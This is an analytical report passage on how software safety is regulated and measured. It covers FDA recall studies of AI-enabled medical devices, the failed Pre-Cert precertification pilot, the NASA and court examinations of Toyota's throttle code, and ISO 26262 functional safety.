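Several studies have estimated how many device recalls come from software. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted recalls of 510(k) devices by recorded root cause, separating devices with AI from the rest. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers only AI devices. The review *Evidence-based clinical engineering* describes an earlier study by Alemzadeh and colleagues of recalls from 2006 to 2011. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* traced the direct causes of the most serious pump recalls.

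| What the researchers counted | Number | Due to software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device recalls, 2006–2011 | 5,294 | about 15% | *Evidence-based clinical engineering* |
| Recalls of 510(k) devices without AI | 43,100 | 9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Recalls of 510(k) devices with AI | 162 | 46% | Chen and colleagues |
| Recalls of AI devices | 113 | 75% | *Benefit-Risk Reporting* |
| Direct causes of Class I pump recalls | 72 | 24% | *A Hazard Analysis* |

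The estimates for AI devices range from 46% to 75%, partly because the studies sorted causes differently. In the data Chen and colleagues used, the root cause comes mainly from the manufacturer's investigation, which the FDA then checks. For devices without AI, a quarter of recalls are listed as "other" or "under investigation by firm", so 9% is probably too low. For AI devices, 23% were still under investigation. A confusing screen may also count as a device design fault, even though software draws it.

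None of these figures is a failure rate. A device whose software rarely fails can still have mostly software recalls if its hardware fails even less often or if it has no hardware.

### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA has cleared more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them to help doctors read medical images. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) checked 950 of them against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Firms had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 events.

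Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Short follow-up inflates this figure, because devices cleared in late 2023 had not been followed long enough to have a late recall recorded. The study also estimated the risk of recall over time, counting each device only for as long as it could be observed. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, a further 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that, so the yearly risk fell from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then to under 1%.

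Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on existing patient data. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. If a device with reported validation had a 4% chance of a recall, odds 2.8 times as high would mean a chance of about 10%.

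Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner. The companies may also sell more units, which gives more people a chance to find a fault, and the researchers did not adjust for how much each device was used. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's numbers, although they came from public FDA records.

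*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) found a weaker link with validation among 903 AI devices, 43 of which firms had recalled. The raw recall rates resemble the earlier result, at 7.8% for devices with no clinical performance study, 7.2% for those with missing information, and 2.6% for those with a study. After the researchers adjusted for more than 30 other variables, missing information was associated with a recall hazard 1.39 times as high. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no link or a large one. For a typical radiology device, the model estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one.

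Hardware is one possible reason for the difference. Firms had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. If the combined devices were also less likely to have a clinical study, part of the apparent effect of validation would be due to the equipment.

Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because their variables included problems reported after each device went on sale. If clinical validation prevents such problems, adjusting for them removes part of its benefit from the estimate. Their statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero, to avoid false findings when there are many variables and only 43 recalls. The true difference could therefore be larger than their estimate, but it might still not be causal, since careful firms may both run clinical studies and build better devices. Missing validation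 is a reasonable warning sign for a hospital choosing a device, but we cannot tell from these studies how many recalls the FDA would prevent by requiring a trial.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

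### What recall counts miss

A recall happens only if a device has a fault, someone notices it and the firm decides to act. Suppose one firm's devices have ten serious faults, and it corrects eight through recalls. A rival's devices have 20 serious faults, and it corrects six the same way. The rival has fewer recalls but leaves 14 faults in use, while the first firm leaves two. A regulator that judges firms by their recalls, without knowing how hard each looks for faults, could penalise the more careful one. The FDA inspection study, which judged plants by their recalls, has the same weakness.

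Adverse-event reports might help, but recalled devices often have none. Of the 43 recalled AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found no adverse-event report for 26 of 40 recalled devices. A missing report is not always a failure of reporting, since the maker may have found the fault in its own tests before it hurt anyone. Still, a regulator relying on reports would have had no warning of more than half of these recalls.

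The reports do carry some information. In the same study, firms recalled 14 of the 36 AI devices with adverse-event reports, compared with 26 of the 655 without. Combining data from different countries also helps. Ren and colleagues found 25 devices that appeared in European safety notices but not in MAUDE, and firms had recalled seven of them in the United States. But reports can be slow to appear in MAUDE. One that a co-author of *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* submitted in July 2011, about a security weakness in a defibrillator, took nine months.

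Faults in AI devices are harder to notice. When a pump stops, an alarm sounds or a nurse sees it, but when software misses a tumour on a scan, the result looks like any other negative. The patient may learn of the cancer a year later without anyone connecting the late diagnosis to the device. A maker may also fix the software in a routine update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues say their study could not count such updates. In August 2026 the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) expanded its problem-reporting network to cover AI errors and called for more data on them.

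### The FDA's turn towards testing and monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA tried to shift some of device makers' effort from documents to testing with its guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025). The guidance covers software that firms use to make devices and run their quality systems, such as programs that control a production line or track complaints. Makers must validate this software, which in practice had often meant written test scripts and records at every stage. The FDA reissued the guidance in February 2026 to match the move to ISO 13485.

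Under the guidance, a maker works out what would happen if each software function failed. The process risk is high if a failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. In one of the FDA's examples, a program orders materials and sends them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should catch a wrong delivery, so the risk is not high. If the program also does the checking, the risk is high and the maker needs stronger evidence.

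For lower risks, the maker can do less, by relying on work the software's supplier has already done or by using unscripted testing. In unscripted testing, testers explore the software and try inputs that have caused trouble before, instead of following written steps. Testers who can press keys in odd ways are more likely than those following a script to find a key bounce, in which one press registers more than once.

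The guidance does not apply to software inside the device, so it would not change how a maker tests the pump's keypad. For that software, the FDA still refers makers to its older validation guidance, which warns that testing alone is often insufficient and emphasizes preventing defects during development. The new approach is still a process rule, although it focuses the work on functions that could hurt someone. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, reported that the agency had added examples and definitions but had not adopted some firms' suggestions to align the text more closely with similar guidance.

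The FDA has also begun to look for outcome evidence on AI devices, and in 2025 it asked the public how to measure their performance in real use. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), notes that makers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. Performance can drift when a hospital buys a new scanner, treats different patients or changes its guidelines. The FDA asked which measures hospitals and makers use, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer look and how people respond when performance falls. The request proposed no rules, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

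In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. The paper covered monitoring after sale and proposed assessing risk on two scales, how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported this approach but asked for refinements in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

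The first practical step was an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. In November, Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) had reported that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices after installation. Marcus Schabacker, who leads ECRI, urged hospitals buying AI devices to decide how they would detect a failure and who could take the device offline.

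Monitoring could avoid the weaknesses of recalls if hospitals checked a random sample of a device's results, whether or not anyone had complained. For rare conditions, the sample would have to be large. If five in every 1,000 people screened have a certain cancer and the device misses one cancer in ten, it misses one cancer for every 2,000 people screened. Radiologists would have to re-read about 40,000 scans to find 20 misses. Several hospitals could share the work, but only if they all used the same version of the software.

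## The FDA precertification pilot of 2017 to 2022

A software maker normally describes its development process in each premarket submission, repeating much of the description every time. In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot, Pre-Cert, to test whether it could examine a company's process once and then give its products a lighter review, or none. In return, the company would provide outcome evidence by sharing data on how its products performed in use.

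The FDA argued that its rules, which Congress enacted in 1976, suited hardware better than software. Hardware makers modify their devices every few months or years, while software developers modify their products every few weeks or months. The pilot covered only software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a program that looks for tumours on scans, so it excluded the software inside an infusion pump.

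According to Applied Clinical Trials, the FDA chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* criticises the list for leaning towards large corporations, since smaller firms produce many of the innovations in digital health.

### The planned exchange

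The FDA set out the four-step scheme in a working model, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), and issued a test plan and a regulatory framework under the same title.

Precertification began with an "excellence appraisal" of the company, or of a business unit that the company chose. Over two to five days, FDA staff would look for evidence of five qualities: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. They would talk to engineers and clinicians and follow some products through development. The FDA did not intend the appraisal as a compliance audit. A company that showed all five qualities would receive level 1 precertification if it had a limited record of delivering products, or level 2 if it had a proven one.

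Each company would choose its own indicators to demonstrate these qualities. One example in the working model is the number of old bugs that return after an update, which has some bearing on safety. Another is a company that tracks how quickly it brings changes to market and the ratio of positive to negative reactions to new features. Those indicators suit a firm that wants more users, but positive reactions don't show that an app is safe, because people may like one that gives them bad advice.

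As the next step, the FDA planned to use a risk scale from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, to decide whether a product needed review. The scale runs from type I, the lowest risk, to type IV, based on how ill the patient is and how much the software influences care.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care, e.g. by sorting urgent cases | Software informs care, e.g. by listing options |
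|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A new type IV product would always need a review. A level 1 company could launch certain lower-risk products without review, and a level 2 company could also launch some moderate-risk products. Precertified companies could make minor changes to any product without review.

Products that still needed a review would get a shorter one. The FDA would keep the parts of the file that concern the product, such as the hazard analysis, clinical data and performance test results. It would drop much of the material on development because it regarded many of the usual software documents as "surrogates" for a well-defined and repeatable process, which the appraisal would already have covered. *Updates to FDA's Software Pre-Certification Program* (2019), published on the law firm-run FDA Law Blog, doubted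 that this would save much time. It noted that the documents the FDA planned to drop were a small part of the file and seldom caused delays, while reviewers would still have to work through the clinical data.

After launch, the company would monitor health results, users' experience and the software's reliability. In one of the FDA's examples, a program marks suspected disease on scans and records the radiologist's final reading. The maker sees false alarms becoming more common, traces them to a software defect and sends out a correction. Such data would avoid some weaknesses of recall counts but would not reveal a tumour that both the program and the radiologist missed.

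The company would also propose which data to collect, subject to the FDA's agreement, and the FDA planned to look mainly at trends and summaries instead of raw data. The FDA would have relied heavily on the company's own figures, and the experiment in Gujarat showed how misleading reported figures can be when nobody repeats the measurements.

### Objections to the plan

In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, sent the FDA a 12-page letter with more than 50 questions. They asked which laws allowed the scheme and, as Comstock (2018) reported, how the agency would pay for it without the usual fees from companies. In a passage that MedTech Dive quoted, they also objected that the pilot relied heavily on development standards and later data to shorten or eliminate premarket review.

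Some in the industry shared the legal concern. In remarks that Epstein Becker Green reproduced, Brad Thompson, a lawyer for the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, said the FDA had "waffled" between postponing the question of its authority and designing a scheme that existing law could support. Bakul Patel, who led the FDA's digital health work, had told RAPS that the agency would test the scheme in 2019 within its current powers.

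In its regulatory framework, the FDA said it would use the De Novo route, an existing path to market for new types of low- to moderate-risk device. It would keep the appraisal records on file, and the company would submit only the legally required information missing from them. This approach covered the pilot but not the plan to let some moderate-risk products skip review, and the FDA acknowledged in its working model that the full scheme might need a new law.

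The American Medical Association objected to the level 1 certificate, which a company could earn without ever having made a medical device. As RAPS reported, the association thought excellence should mean "a track record of proven performance—not just policies and processes". The FDA kept both levels. It replied in the working model that a newcomer with a sound culture and good systems should have a chance to take part, and that precertified companies' products would have to meet the same legal standard as other products. The dispute was partly about evidence, because a newcomer has no outcomes to show and the FDA could judge it only by its methods.

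### Testing the scheme against ordinary review

The FDA wanted to know whether an appraisal and a streamlined review would provide an "equivalent basis" for deciding that a product was safe and effective. Staff extracted the product-specific parts of files the agency had already reviewed and gave them to experienced reviewers, along with a mock appraisal summary based on visits to the pilot companies and public comments. In its mid-year update, the FDA (2019) reported that the reviewers generally thought they could reach a decision from this material, and concluded that the approach was feasible. It did not report how many files they had read or how often their decisions matched the original ones. Reviewers can also believe they have enough information and still miss a fault.

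The other test used new products. The FDA appraised a company, which then submitted the usual full application. Agency staff built a "mock" package from the appraisal and the product-specific parts of the application, and hid the rest from a separate review team. That team tried to reach a judgement from the mock package and could ask to see particular hidden parts if it found gaps. The FDA then based its official decision on the full application. If the team rarely needed the hidden parts, that would suggest the appraisal could replace them.

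This design compared the new scheme with the old one rather than with patient outcomes. If a program misread images from one make of scanner and neither review detected it, the two reviews would agree, and their agreement would count in favour of the new scheme even though both had let a dangerous product through. The comparison was reasonable if the aim was to avoid lowering the existing standard, but it could not show that either review prevented harm.

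The FDA planned to treat the model as confirmed once it stayed unchanged over several submissions. FDA Law Blog pointed out that the agency had not justified this endpoint or specified how many submissions and reviewers it would involve. The FDA would ask a company the same questions about a test plan. The model might also stay unchanged only because companies submitted few difficult products.

The FDA reported in *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) that reviewers differed over which hidden documents they needed. The agency also found many company measures of reliability and user experience, but had more trouble finding measures of whether patients benefited. It planned to rely on products it had already authorised for its next round of tests. This would give it more cases, but approved products alone cannot show whether a streamlined review would stop a product that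 a full review would reject.

### Why the pilot ended

The FDA closed the pilot in September 2022 with a final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, which explains why the scheme was impractical under existing law. The FDA had limited the pilot to nine participants partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects identical information from ten or more people or companies. The FDA also worked with some other volunteers on tests.

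The De Novo route further reduced the number of products in the pilot, because few of the participants' products were eligible. This left the FDA with too few to test the scheme properly. When the FDA authorises a device through De Novo, it can set "special controls", which are requirements for every later device of the same type. Controls written for the pilot would therefore have applied to competitors that had never joined it, and the FDA had no way to prevent this. The FDA authorised no products through the pilot and precertified no companies.

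The FDA could not make participants provide more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but it was hard to compare. The FDA collected more than 250 indicators from the companies, public comments and published work, and many measured similar things under different names or with different formulas. One company might count every complaint and another only those still open. The FDA sorted the indicators into nine groups, including complaints, defects, security and failed updates, but did not develop a consistent method for using them to judge companies.

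The appraisals also produced results too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA had deliberately started without fixed criteria so that it could learn which ones mattered. Reviewers could work with a brief statement that a company was precertified, if nobody expected them to check it, or with a detailed report that they could examine in full. Summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, observed that a detailed report could be as much work as the documents it was meant to replace.

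The FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The FDA thus partly conceded the senators' point about judging the company instead of the product. It still thought that appraisals could shorten the remaining reviews, but said that a new approach would need legislation. Lenz noted that the agency gave few details of the powers it wanted.

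As of July 2026, the FDA's page on the *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* still listed the pilot as complete, named no successor, and repeated that a new approach would require a change in the law. In *Digital Health Precertification*, Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, has called for the agency to revive the scheme with more support from Congress.

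### Whether appraisals predict safety

The FDA assumed that rigorous development processes produce safe and effective software, but the pilot did not test this assumption. The final report does not compare companies' appraisal results with later recalls, injuries or errors in use. The FDA did find indicators of how well a process was working more informative than written procedures alone, which supports looking beyond paperwork but does not link the indicators to harm.

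A parallel FDA pilot had a similar gap. From January 2018 the agency used a version of CMMI, a commercial model for grading how mature an organisation's processes are, to appraise medical device factories. The CMMI Institute, which owns the model, reported that 46 sites were taking part and that more than 80% of participants surveyed saw direct value for product quality. The survey is some evidence of benefit, but companies that volunteer for an appraisal and get lighter regulation in return are likely to speak well of it.

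In the study by Ball and colleagues, FDA inspection results predicted recalls, which is some reason to think that appraisals could predict safety. But the inspection results were less predictive when the same investigator kept returning, and Pre-Cert relied on a collaborative relationship between the company and its appraisers. The final report proposed dedicated appraisal teams to make the results more consistent. If the same team returned to a company each time, its judgement might weaken in the same way.

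Even if the FDA had precertified all nine companies, they would have been too few to show whether precertified products were safer. Suppose each had launched five products, 45 in total. Lee and colleagues found a first-year recall rate of 3.4% for AI devices, and at that rate one or two of 45 ordinary products would be recalled. If none of the precertified products had been recalled, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their recall rate at 3/45, or 6.7%, about twice the ordinary rate. A first year without recalls would therefore not have shown that they were safer.

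The FDA also chose the nine companies from volunteers, so it had no sample of badly run companies for comparison. A useful study would assess a wide range of companies before launch, hide the scores from the people who investigate faults, and follow every product for several years, counting errors relative to use. The FDA lacked the power to require data from unwilling companies, which such a study would need.

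## Toyota's throttle software and the ISO 26262 standard

No US regulator reviews a file on a car before it goes on sale, as the FDA does for an infusion pump. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government usually learns about faults later, from owners or manufacturers. The best-known dispute over car software, about Toyotas that accelerated on their own, therefore began with complaints, and the source code was examined only years later.

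### Complaints and recalls

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which controls how much air enters the engine. In cars with electronic throttle control, sensors measure the pedal's position and software controls how far a motor opens the throttle. Toyota introduced this system on the Camry in the 2002 model year. By late 2003, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had identified 38 complaints about recent Camrys that might involve the throttle electronics.

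NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) lists eight investigations of unintended acceleration in Toyotas since 2000. The two that the agency started itself led to recalls, for floor mats and a trim panel that could trap the pedal. None of the other six, which began wholly or partly with outside petitions, led to a recall. In one from 2004, many drivers told investigators that they had braked hard with no effect. For that to happen, the brakes would have had to fail at the same moment as the throttle, and the investigators found no failed parts or stored fault codes.

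On 28 August 2009 a Lexus on loan from a dealer was in a fatal high-speed crash near San Diego. Investigators found a floor mat designed for a larger Lexus model melted onto the accelerator pedal. Three days earlier, another customer had complained that the mat trapped the pedal in the same car. Toyota announced in October that it would reshape or replace the pedals on 3.8 million vehicles. In January 2010 it added 1.1 million more and also recalled 2.3 million vehicles, some of them already covered by the earlier action, because their pedals could stick or return slowly.

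Both defects were mechanical, but many critics blamed the electronics. The Department of Transportation fined Toyota nearly $16.4 million for reporting the problems late, according to Edmunds' *NASA Says Vehicle Electronic Throttles Safe*. NHTSA normally received 30,000 to 40,000 complaints a year about all makes of vehicle, but it received more than 50,000 in the first nine months of 2010. The agency attributed the volume and timing of the complaints about acceleration mainly to publicity, so the rise is weak evidence of how often the cars failed.

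### NASA's search for an electronic cause

In March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to look for weaknesses in the electronics that could realistically cause unintended acceleration. The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August, mostly on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, because 2005 Camrys had a consistently high rate of complaints per car sold. The team read the code in offices that Toyota controlled and sent Toyota's engineers more than 100 requests for information.

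The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes how engineers ran three static analysis tools on the code, simulated the control algorithms, and estimated whether tasks could run too long. They also applied model checking to the parts most likely to open the throttle wrongly, using a computer to explore every possible sequence of events in a simplified version of the software. Elsewhere in the study, engineers took apart a faulty pedal and applied strong electromagnetic fields to six cars that had drawn complaints.

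NASA found no car that would repeatedly open its throttle wide on its own, and no software defect that would cause this by itself. It found that two electrical faults together could, in theory, do so. The pedal sends two signals for the computer to compare, and the faults would have to imitate a valid pair, which required resistances within a narrow range and the right order of events. Most other combinations of faults would leave a stored error code, so if such faults were common, dealers would have seen many codes. Warranty records showed no such pattern of codes.

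In 2010 NHTSA also inspected vehicles that had crashed in alleged incidents of sudden acceleration. Their data recorders indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator and had either not braked or braked only in the last second or so, except in one case involving a trapped pedal. NHTSA concluded that drivers pressing the wrong pedal probably explained most complaints about sudden acceleration at low speed, and that floor mats probably explained the rarer long incidents at high speed.

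Transportation secretary Ray LaHood said in a U.S. Department of Transportation press release, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA had claimed only that it found no such software defect with the tools it used. Testing of the compiled program as a whole began so late that it gave only intermediate results. The car also stored nothing about the state of its software before an incident. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the study, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

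### The software evidence in Bookout v. Toyota

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a lawsuit over a 2005 Camry crash that injured the driver and killed her passenger. The plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle and pointed to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the driver had been braking against an open throttle. Their software experts were Philip Koopman and Michael Barr, whose team had studied the source code.

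Much of their case concerned the *stack*, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data. If the stack outgrows its space, it can overwrite other data. Recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, makes the stack's maximum size hard to predict. NASA had also examined the stack, the coding rules and the tasks, which are the small programs that take turns on the processor.

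| Issue | NASA | Plaintiffs' experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules | Found breaches of 14 of the 35 industry rules it checked | Counted 81,514 breaches of the 2004 industry rules |
| Shared data | Counted 9,273 variables open to the whole program; a few random checks found no errors | Criticised the thousands of global variables |
| Stack use | Reported Toyota's estimate of 1,688 of 4,096 bytes (41%), excluding recursion | Put it at about 94% |
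| Failure of a task | Thought a stalled program would very probably reset itself | Argued that a task could die and leave the throttle open |

*Toyota's killer firmware*, an article on the trial, explains the gap in the stack estimates. Barr said that Toyota had missed some function calls, about 350 library and assembly functions, and the operating system's own use of the stack. The processor had no memory protection to catch an overflow. Toyota had told NASA that recursion could happen at most once on any path through the code, but NASA traced one of the three places where recursion occurred and found two loops. NASA did not analyse the other two places.

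Barr argued that corrupted memory could kill "Task X", which set the throttle angle and monitored the pedal. In a test for the plaintiffs, a car accelerated from its cruise-control speed of 68 mph to more than 90 mph after the task died, and no safety feature intervened for about 30 seconds. If the task died while the driver was already braking, the driver had to release the brake completely before the car would recover. Barr later wrote, in a statement quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), that this was the malfunction NASA had "sought but couldn't find". The test did not show that the task had died in the Oklahoma crash.

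An engineer who reviewed the trial materials for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine found Barr's account of the crash not credible. The plaintiffs had hired Koopman and Barr, and several carmakers have hired the engineer's company since the review.

The evidence on coding rules was also open to dispute. MISRA, a motor-industry body, publishes rules for writing safer C code. *Toyota Unintended Acceleration and the Big Bowl of “Spaghetti” Code* reports that Barr counted 81,514 violations of these rules, and cites a rule of thumb of one major bug for every 30 violations, which would give the Camry about 2,700 major bugs. But many violations may be harmless. The two most common in NASA's check, with more than 2,600 cases each, concerned shorthand definitions that make code harder to read without necessarily making it wrong.

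Toyota had its own coding rules, which it sometimes broke. For example, NASA found at least 105 places where the code lacked a required instruction for handling unexpected values. Toyota told NASA that it followed about half of the MISRA rules, but EE Journal (2013) reported that Toyota used only 11 and violated five of those. Another measure of the same process favored Toyota. One of NASA's tools gave 0.74 warnings per thousand lines of code, and NASA regarded any figure near or below one as a sign of a well-managed process.

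On 24 October 2013 the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million, according to an article reposted in Mecrisp-Stellaris' *Critical Systems*. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages, and then began talks to settle hundreds of similar claims. In March 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal case over misleading statements about the floor mats and sticky pedals, not about the software.

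The jury and NHTSA could reach different conclusions partly because they had to answer different questions. To force a recall, NHTSA would have to prove that a substantial number of failures had occurred or were likely, and that they posed an unreasonable risk. The jury had to decide only whether a defect had probably caused one crash. Neither had a record of the software failing in a car on the road, so poor coding practice mattered mainly as a reason to think that such a failure was possible.

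### How ISO 26262 works

NASA had suggested that NHTSA consider the controls that railways, aerospace, the military and medicine apply to safety-critical functions. Later in 2011 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 for cars. The 2005 Camry predates it, so the Toyota case cannot show whether the standard works.

ISO 26262 concerns *functional safety*, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard would cover a software fault that opened the throttle, but not a floor mat that trapped a pedal or a driver who pressed the wrong pedal.

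Developers begin by defining the system and asking how it could malfunction and in which driving situations. They then score each combination of malfunction and situation on the three scales that determine its ASIL. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* sets them out:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- Exposure, or how often the situation arises, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
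- Controllability by the driver runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A hazard that scores zero on any scale needs no ASIL. Otherwise the rating comes from a grid, reproduced in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, that is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

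Suppose the throttle opens fully while a car is following another in traffic. A collision could kill someone, so severity is S3. Drivers are in traffic on most trips, so exposure is E4. If the developers think that more than one driver in ten would fail to avoid harm, controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

The controllability score depends heavily on judgement. In NHTSA's tests, 15 to 44 pounds of force on the brake pedal held a stationary Camry at full throttle. After repeated pumping had used up the power assistance, it took 87 to 268 pounds. Developers who assume that nearly everyone brakes once and firmly could choose C2, which would lower the rating to ASIL C, or even C1, which would lower it to ASIL B. They would then face less strict recommendations for the same software.

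The developers next set a safety goal for each hazard, such as preventing the throttle from opening without a command. They break the goals down into requirements for the whole system, then for its hardware and software. Each step produces documents that the standard calls *work products*, including the hazard analysis, designs and test reports. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes how the safety case links the goals to evidence, which can include tests, mathematical checks and expert opinion. This evidence is close to the direct evidence the National Research Council wanted. But according to the handbook *Automotive System Safety*, the safety case also compiles work products to show compliance with the standard. A reviewer therefore has to distinguish evidence that the throttle is safe from evidence that the team followed the standard.

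In a confirmation review, someone other than the author checks whether a key work product is adequate. Separate audits check whether the team followed its process, and a functional safety assessment judges the system as a whole. Reviewers generally need more independence at higher ASILs. Under the strictest requirement, the reviewer must come from a department or organisation that the developers do not control, but can still work for the same carmaker. Auditors under the new system in Gujarat were more independent. According to its foreword, the 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* made the confirmation measures "objective oriented". This should encourage reviewers to ask whether the work achieved its purpose.

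ISO 26262 would have made some of Toyota's choices harder to defend. Its software part strongly recommends avoiding recursion at ASIL C and D, and advises developers to avoid global variables or justify using them. Toyota told NASA it had deliberately used recursion so that it could reuse code without retesting it. A developer could still give such a reason under the standard, but an assessor would have to decide whether to accept it.

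### Who checks the carmaker

No US law requires carmakers to follow ISO 26262. They must certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly set performance tests. In brake tests, for example, the driver normally pushes the pedal with no more than about 112 pounds of force, and the car must still meet the braking requirements. These rules regulate outcomes, but they measure results on a test track instead of harm on the road. Carmakers run the tests themselves and do not have to show NHTSA how they developed their software.

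A manufacturer must recall vehicles that breach a standard or have a safety defect. Most recalls begin without an NHTSA investigation, although its investigations lead to many of the largest. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), they influenced 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, and those 102 covered about half of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled. NHTSA can investigate a manufacturer's methods once it suspects a defect, as it did with Toyota, but by then people are already driving the cars.

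In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, usually after an approved testing organisation has examined it against EU rules and United Nations regulations. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under it. For complex electronic braking and steering, the maker must also explain its safety concept and let the testers check how the system responds to faults. UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates go further and require an audit of the maker's management system. Automated driving has separate rules. Type approval does not generally require ISO 26262 either, but makers can use documents produced under it as evidence.

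Type approval can catch faults before a car is sold, but not all of them. McKinsey found that major US recalls also tended to happen in other large markets, including Germany, when the same models were sold there with parts from the same supplier. The comparison starts with US recalls, so it cannot show how many faults type approval prevented.

### Software recalls and the missing evaluation

If ISO 26262 worked, one might expect fewer recalls for faulty software after 2011. NHTSA does not count these separately in its annual reports, but it does count recalls that manufacturers fixed at least partly with over-the-air software updates. The table combines the 2025 report with NHTSA's *2024 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2025).

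| Year | Vehicle recalls | Vehicles recalled (millions) | With an over-the-air fix (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 784 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 2021 | 987 | 28.9 | 2.0 | 7% |
| 2022 | 932 | 31.0 | 5.2 | 17% |
| 2023 | 894 | 34.8 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 2024 | 950 | 29.4 | 6.8 | 23% |
| 2025 | 891 | 29.3 | 4.4 | 15% |

Over-the-air fixes have become much more common, but the number of vehicles they cover varies widely from year to year because a few recalls are very large. Tesla made three quarters of the vehicles covered in 2024. One of its recalls that year covered 2.2 million cars because the lettering on some warning lights was too small, and an update enlarged it. A recall like this adds millions to the total but doesn't show how often software endangers anyone.

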